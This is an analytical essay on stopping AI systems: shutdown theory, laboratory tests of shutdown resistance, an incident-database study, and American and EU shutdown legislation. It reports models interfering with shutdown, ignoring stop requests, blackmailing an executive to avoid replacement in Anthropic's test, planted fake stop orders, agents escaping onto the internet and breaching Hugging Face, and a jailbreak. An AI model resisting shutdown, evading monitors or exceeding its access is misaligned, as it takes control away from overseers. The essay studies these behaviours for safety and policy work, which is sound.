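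The usual argument that a machine would resist being switched off is based on its objective and does not assume that it fears death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it fails, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes this line as a starting point. The same reasoning applies to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with many different final goals.

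Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, and that one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on would then serve one goal and damage another, and nobody can predict the result without knowing how much weight the system gives each goal. The objection is stronger for catastrophes, because many goals would be much harder to reach after a catastrophe. The coffee argument therefore gives regulators a good reason to test for resistance, but it doesn't show how common resistance will be.

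### Four proposals and their assumptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. As Perez summarises the result, such a system can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them, and designers can make only some learning algorithms "safely interruptible". Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each box it delivers, and staff halt it whenever it enters a crowded aisle. An ordinary learner might start avoiding the staff, while a safely interruptible one would learn the same habits as if nobody had ever halted it. The main assumption is that the halt takes effect whenever staff trigger it, so the work does not show that a clever system could never block one.

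In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which a machine is unsure what its user wants and treats the user's decision as information. Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a user who knows whether the plan is good and will switch the machine off if it isn't, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does best by letting the user control the switch.

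The machine benefits from waiting for the user's decision only if it remains uncertain about its plan and the user judges well. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so going ahead is better when *e* exceeds 40%. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if there is any chance that the user will wrongly switch it off.

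The philosopher Elliott Thornley modeled a system that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Five are familiar conditions on consistent preferences and planning. The sixth is that the system doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

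Thorstad points out that nobody in this model asks the system to stop. A request can change behaviour. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on may end badly, as in the off-switch game. And a system that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent to tampering after someone had asked it to stop. This is a good answer for systems that care about human wishes, but it offers no protection against others.

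Thornley's own remedy is to train systems to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents this way in simple grid games and got nearly optimal results by their own measures. Thorstad argues that the remedy makes agents less useful. In one small game, an agent has two moves in which to collect coins, but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring.

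Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal, with useful work as a secondary goal to pursue if it can't reach its off switch. The developer puts the system in a deliberately weak sandbox, places the switch just outside, and surrounds both with a second sandbox that is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry the developer should also give the system a quick route to the switch. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, visiting a particular web page could shut the system down. The system would do useful work while it was weak and turn itself off if it became dangerous.

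For this to work, developers must foresee every dangerous ability, and the system must actually pursue the goal they gave it. Developers must also treat a shutdown as a warning, but Conitzer worries that they might instead strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, each time with a more capable system. People might also come to depend on a system that later reaches the switch. Conitzer therefore presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods.

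### Palisade's maths test

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. Palisade tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, according to Perez.

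Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

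The position of the instruction also mattered. Perez notes that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when Palisade put the instruction in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers would naturally put it in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. A company that relied on a written rule to keep its agents stoppable could therefore be putting that rule in the less effective place.

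In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, even though the system prompt told it to allow shutdown. Palisade had found interference in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. The repeat had so few runs that the difference may be due to chance.

### Survival, persistence or confusion

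One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. The most striking evidence comes from separate experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Models working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Perez. Most models still did so when being replaced did not conflict with any goal Anthropic had given them. However, the scenario was highly artificial, and Anthropic could not tell whether the blackmail resulted from self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

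A team at Google DeepMind thought that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous because they told the models both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority. The team told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared, even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The BlueDot participant tried similar instructions on o4-mini and saw no interference in 100 runs, a result still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

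Over-persistence on the task explains more of the evidence from the maths test than a survival drive does. The models always complied when the DeepMind team let them finish their maths before asking them to shut down. A survival drive would have given them as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

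This is only partly reassuring, because a system can resist shutdown without any drive to survive. Russell's coffee machine resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and the models in Palisade's test seem to have resisted for the same reason. It is more reassuring that clear instructions could override the task, but researchers disagree about whether this will remain true. A system might acquire a lasting goal in training that its developers never intended, and an instruction about which task comes first might not override that goal.

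Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that once the models had clear instructions, the problem was largely with Grok 4. These are fair reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results. But for a regulator, one widely used model that ignores an order to stop would be enough to justify a second way of stopping it.

### Tests on 2026 models

More recent experiments use ordinary work instead of a puzzle. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and looked at what the model did next. The team, which includes Thornley, ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget.

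An agent has good reason to doubt a sudden order to stop, since an attacker might have sent it. The researchers therefore let the agents check each request's digital signature. With this check, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

They also ran smaller tests without the check. In some of these, they planted a fake stop order in the data the agent was reading, and the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

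| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Wrongly stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

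When stop requests carried no signature, the models that obeyed real ones most reliably were mostly also the easiest to fool with fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but stopped for most of the fakes. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but also almost a quarter of the real requests. Obeying the wrong person can do damage. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A law that requires agents to obey a stop order should therefore also require a way to verify who sent it.

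In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished work. In another test, the same model treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

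The models' stated reasons fit persistence with the task and doubt about the request better than self-preservation. On Terminal-Bench 2, the stated reason was that the request looked suspicious in 39% of the failures and that the task came first in 22%. A wish to survive was not among the main categories. However, a stated reason may not be the real one, and on the other set of programming tasks the models gave no reason in about half the failures.

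In 77% of the failures in tests without a signature check, the agent neither refused nor asked for a delay, and usually just kept working. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures. Watching what agents do is more promising. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

These rates can't be compared with Palisade's because Biyani and colleagues counted a model as failing if it simply kept working, while Palisade counted only interference with the shutdown. Grok 4.6's low rates therefore don't prove that xAI fixed the problem Palisade found in Grok 4. The newer tests also recorded the response to a single request and blocked any commands the model issued, so they do not show whether an agent would have stayed off. Nor would they count it as a failure if an agent persuaded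 its operator never to send a shutdown request.

The models' ability to recognise tests may also have affected the results, though probably less in the sessions with real developers. AI judges found these sessions much harder to recognise as tests than the standard programming tasks.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied what agents do when nobody orders them to stop but a shutdown or another obstacle threatens their work. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to save a machine-learning run before a cost-control system ended it. The agent could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

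The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. This is not a rate of shutdown resistance, because some tasks had shortcuts unrelated to shutdown, such as spending another team's budget without approval. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This again suggests persistence. Letting an agent save its work and report that it could not finish is a simple precaution that may give it less reason to interfere with a shutdown.

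### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied past incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of public reports of harm and near harm involving AI that a non-profit maintains. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

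Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. Companies ended 76 of the other 241, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because of its racist posts. Government agencies ended 58, including those involving the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Courts ended 41, including one over a face-recognition system in the São Paulo metro, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cutoff built into the system ended only 32, though this is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

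The 80% figure partly reflects how Perez defines a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child, who suffered minor bruises, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Even someone holding a kill switch could rarely prevent harm that takes a second or two. The database also tends to miss successful stops, because prevented incidents are less likely to reach the news.

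### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked what could have stopped the systems in the 972 incidents, and found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all of them. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In 506 of the other 632, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal power or duty to use them. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

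Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and fairness for years. Courts could easily have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

For agents the pattern reverses, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Those 30 cases seem to support laws that require developers to build better ways of stopping agents, but they provide little evidence about systems like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Perez's definition of an agent includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents.

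People were also more likely to stop autonomous systems. They did so in 32% of incidents with agents, 23% of those with systems that assist a human decision and 18% of the rest. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous.

### How far to trust the coding

Claude and Codex agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that the coders would have agreed about 63%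 of the time by chance, and only 0.32 for feasibility.

Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance, and most of the remaining doubtful cases were decided against the article's argument. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop, so the 80% figure does not depend on how Perez resolved the disagreements. Two models can still make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five.

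The split between authority and technology is much less secure, and Perez has no agreement figure for it. It also depends heavily on a rule that required coders to classify harm from AI-made content on platforms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), as a case of missing authority. Perez argues that the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content, with a remedy that works across borders. But according to the coding instructions, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so the harm could just as well be classified as a case of missing technology.

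Both coders cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Moving all 249 to the other category would reverse the overall result, leaving 257 cases of missing authority and 375 of missing technology. When Perez moves only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, the share attributed to authority falls from 80% to 68%. The finding for agents does not depend on the rule, because authority was missing in so few of those cases. However, it depends on the coders' judgement of which systems were autonomous, and they agreed less often about that than about what stopped the system.

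### Why the record contains so little resistance

Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop or a correction. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political claims into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither incident clearly shows a system trying to avoid shutdown.

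Two incidents in 1,213 are weak evidence that the laboratory results have little to do with real life. Agents account for only about 10% of the record, and a program that makes deepfakes or scores defendants has no way to resist anyone. Resistance also shows only when somebody tries to stop a system, which seldom happened in these incidents. The data end in May 2026, so they omit a later case in which OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet three days after the company shut off their first route.

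The laboratory rates can't fill this gap because they range from 0% to 95% depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request. But they do show that an order to stop is unreliable if it depends on the agent's cooperation. Perez concludes that stopping an agent must rely on controls it cannot alter, such as cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection. This is feasible because the program that turns a model's output into action is ordinary software.

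Perez also proposes a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before settling it, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. In most failures in Biyani and colleagues' programming tests, the agent simply tried to continue its work, and a delay would give someone time to cancel whatever it did next.

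## American shutdown bills

No American law requires AI developers to build controls of this kind, or even to be able to shut down their own models. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Two members of Congress proposed a federal one in July 2026, and a rival bill introduced the same day takes a different approach to emergency stops.

### California's "full shutdown"

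SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which could mean halting the training, the model, or all the copies and modified versions the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down the conditions for a full shutdown.

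The bill also required companies other than developers to be able to stop a model's training: those that ran large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training run. If harm had occurred or was imminent, the state's attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights.

Under the version that reached the governor, developers building the shutdown capability also had to consider the risk that using it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

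Supporters of open-weight models objected that developers could not safely publish weights if they had to be able to stop every copy. The committee replied that the duty covered only models that developers themselves controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This met the objection by exempting downloaded copies. If the wholesaler in the earlier example had run a downloaded model in its back office, the developer would have had no duty to be able to stop it.

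Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. He did not reject the idea of a shutdown capability, but later state laws left it out.

### What the later state laws kept

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the full-shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Between them, the three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo audits, but none gives anyone the power to halt a model.

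SB 53 may have some influence over shutdowns because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to withdraw a model under certain conditions risks a penalty if it breaks the promise, but the company decides whether to make that promise and how to word it.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and enforce them through the department's cybersecurity agency.

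The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This would include the largest AI companies and could include a firm that builds a product on someone else's model.

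Under the revenue test, a new company that released its first powerful model in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so it would be exempt from the duties until at least the following January, however dangerous the model was. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

Open-weight models mostly fall outside the bill. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a "hosted service", and a wholesaler that runs a copy internally earns nothing from selling access to it. A cloud company that hosts the same model for paying customers could qualify if it earned enough. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available.

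### What companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it also doesn't mention halting a training run.

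The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. Suppose a power company uses a model to schedule repairs, and the model starts to misuse its access to other computers. The developer could remove that access while the scheduling continued, or switch the company to last year's model. Either would probably be safer than cutting off the service, provided someone had tested the replacement beforehand.

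The bill does not require such a test or a practice shutdown, although the Secretary can investigate companies and demand documents. It does not require red-teaming either, and defines the term only to exclude what happens during tests from its list of incidents.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident". In one, the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In another, it does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In a third, it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

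Only the provision on deaths and damage requires harm to have occurred. The others let officials act on early signs of trouble, but they could also produce many minor cases. Biyani and colleagues found that agents failed to stop after 1.4% of verified stop requests in recorded sessions with real developers. If continuing after such a request counted as interference, a company whose customers asked agents to stop a million times a day could have to report about 14,000 incidents daily. The Secretary's rules would need to distinguish an agent that finishes a line of code after being told to stop from one that disables its off switch.

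Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for a full investigation but very slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face and lost their access within three days. The bill would also exempt non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might learn little from them.

### Emergency orders

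Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must carry out the order, tell users how it might affect them, and preserve the weights and the records of the system's activity. Keeping the weights allows investigators to study the system and the company to restore it later, but someone must then guard a model the government has judged dangerous. Officials then check compliance, through an audit or inspection if necessary.

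The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during review makes sense when a system may be out of control, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when nobody had settled in advance what it had to prove to get Fable 5 back online.

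Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would quickly ruin the business. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. That is a substantial loss, but a company convinced the order was wrong might pay it for a few days while it fought in court.

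### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

The bill's sponsors present it as an answer to the breach, but it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) therefore lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such a case.

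The answer depends on where a test ends. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. On this view, the attack became an incident when the agents left OpenAI's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the test was still running when the agents attacked, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test.

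Without the exclusion, the breach would fit the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not given them and evaded its restrictions. Nobody would then need to prove $100 million in damage.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. The text is more ambiguous. It defines the technology solely by computing cost and mentions outside customers only when defining the company. OpenAI would probably meet the company definition because of its commercial models, and regulators could then argue that its duties extended to any other model that cost enough to develop.

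The exclusion sensibly spares researchers who try to make a model resist shutdown from having to report every success as an emergency. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by excluding only events confined to systems whose owners had agreed to the test.

Even then, officials could not have ordered a stop before someone worked out whose agents were responsible. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, might help. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), two House members announced the act in September, and it would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them.

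### Whether the Fable 5 jailbreak would count

Rep. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill also addresses the problem behind the withdrawal of Fable 5, when the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law, but the bill's text does not support this claim.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by red-teaming, which the bill excludes. The model also did what its users asked, without resisting a shutdown or hiding from a monitor, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. Officials might argue that writing attack code was a goal Anthropic had not intended, but this would broaden "loss of control" to include almost any successful jailbreak.

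Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident, and in June officials feared what attackers might do with the jailbreak. If criminals had used Fable to cause $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have acted the next day. Before that, the bill would have required Anthropic to be able to suspend a risky pattern of use, but it doesn't clearly give anyone the power to order the suspension.

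The bill is therefore designed mainly for systems that escape control. It offers much less protection against people who misuse a system that follows instructions, the danger most jailbreak testing examines.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as Lieu's bill. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million must publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously.

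If that organisation finds through testing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. METR's staff at Anthropic, by contrast, can only publish what they find. A catastrophic risk means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

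| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep a means of shutdown | Yes, with four required capabilities | No separate duty in the sponsor's summary |
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What justifies an order | An incident that has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
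| First challenge | Secretary has 5 days to reconsider | Secretary has 30 days to hold a hearing and decide |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act fits both incidents better. It covers internal use, so OpenAI's unreleased model would not be exempt, and its definition of catastrophic risk has no general exception for tests. Officials would still have to show that the agents posed a risk on the required scale. In the Fable case, the Secretary could have acted before any attack, but would normally have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first. Any shutdown order would also have had to state the conditions for lifting it.

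Anthropic's main defence in June was that other companies' models could find the same flaws. The FRONTIER Act would make that defence harder for developers to use, because it disregards risks from publicly available information only if people can get similar information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

The developer's right to challenge an order is limited. Courts could review the initial order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose a product for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. By comparison, the Commerce Department kept Fable offline for 18 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office emphasises that the Secretary would have to justify the order at the earlier hearing, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary had chosen, would also conduct that hearing.

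The two bills could complement each other, since a power to order a shutdown is of little use if the company has no means of carrying it out. As written, they could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under its own provisions, unless another law expressly referred to the Act. Lieu's bill does not refer to it, so a developer could challenge some of the Homeland Security Secretary's orders as invalid.

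### The case against a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, among other criticisms, that companies would meet the government's standard and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". The warning is fair for a bill that requires a switch but no practice in using it. However, it supports adding drills more than it supports having no standard, since companies could still compete on every other part of safety.

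Supporters reply that control helps the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in the statement from Rep. Lieu's office. Beall expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers that other companies can't. That is plausible for a bank choosing a payment agent. But if customers reliably rewarded good shutdown controls, developers would add them without a law, and a runaway agent may harm a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face.

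Thierer also fears that officials would abuse the power, particularly over speech. A proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed after 2010 partly because of this fear. The wording of Lieu's bill gives the fear some basis. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok inserted political claims into unrelated answers, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. An administration that disliked a chatbot's politics could call similar behaviour an unintended goal and order a suspension. Such abuse would be much harder if the bill required serious harm, or a credible threat of it, before a suspension.

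The sponsors answer that the government already stops models using laws made for other purposes, and that a clear process would be better. The Fable case supports the first point. However, Lieu's bill would not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so officials could choose whichever law gave the company fewer rights. The FRONTIER Act addresses this more directly by making its procedure exclusive, at least when officials say they are acting against a catastrophic risk.

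Thierer's objection about foreign systems is the hardest to answer. American law does not govern Chinese developers' systems abroad, and the rules could put American companies at a disadvantage. Lieu's bill is not limited to American companies, so it could cover a foreign company that sells access in the United States. But collecting a fine from that company would be hard, and no order could shut down a downloaded copy. The supporters quoted by Lieu's office do not explain how the bill would deal with either problem. Its benefits therefore depend on how many of the most dangerous systems remain on servers that American officials can reach.

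A shutdown could also cut off people who depend on a model. The graduated measures and the duty to notify users may reduce this harm, but the notice comes after the order. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, yet the clause on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. It should also require officials to weigh the harm the shutdown would do.

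### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. Lieu's is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lieu will be better placed to do so because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

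The FRONTIER Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the act could be part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. Since then its sponsors have run into difficulty over state law. The original text would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Shutdown duties are not among those the text lists, so a state might still be able to revive SB 1047's version.

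On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) found that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, who also opposes overriding stricter state laws, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

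Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into a final law. President Trump, who has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, could also veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' strength at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill confined to the kill switch may have the best chance of avoiding a veto, since Trump said in April that there should be a kill switch.

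## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that came into force in August 2024, already contains both tools. It requires developers to red-team the most capable general-purpose models. It also requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and the water supply.

The Act's red-teaming and stop-button duties cover different products. The Act does not require a stop button for frontier models. The maker of a high-risk system must test it and protect it against hackers, but does not have to red-team it.

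The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that the Act has no separate category for agents and that the rules for both models and systems apply to them. But the Act requires a stop button only for high-risk uses, and paying bills isn't one of them. The developer of the model behind the wholesaler's payment agent would therefore have to red-team the model, but nobody would have to give the agent a stop button.

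### Red-teaming under Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can change the EU threshold and designate other models, for example because they are unusually autonomous.

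Developers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

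Article 55 does not specify how long the testing must last, who should do it or what result should stop a release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in some of these details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories test for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using resources like those a real attacker might have, so a quick test with a few well-known jailbreaks would not be enough. They must also guard against models that hide their abilities.

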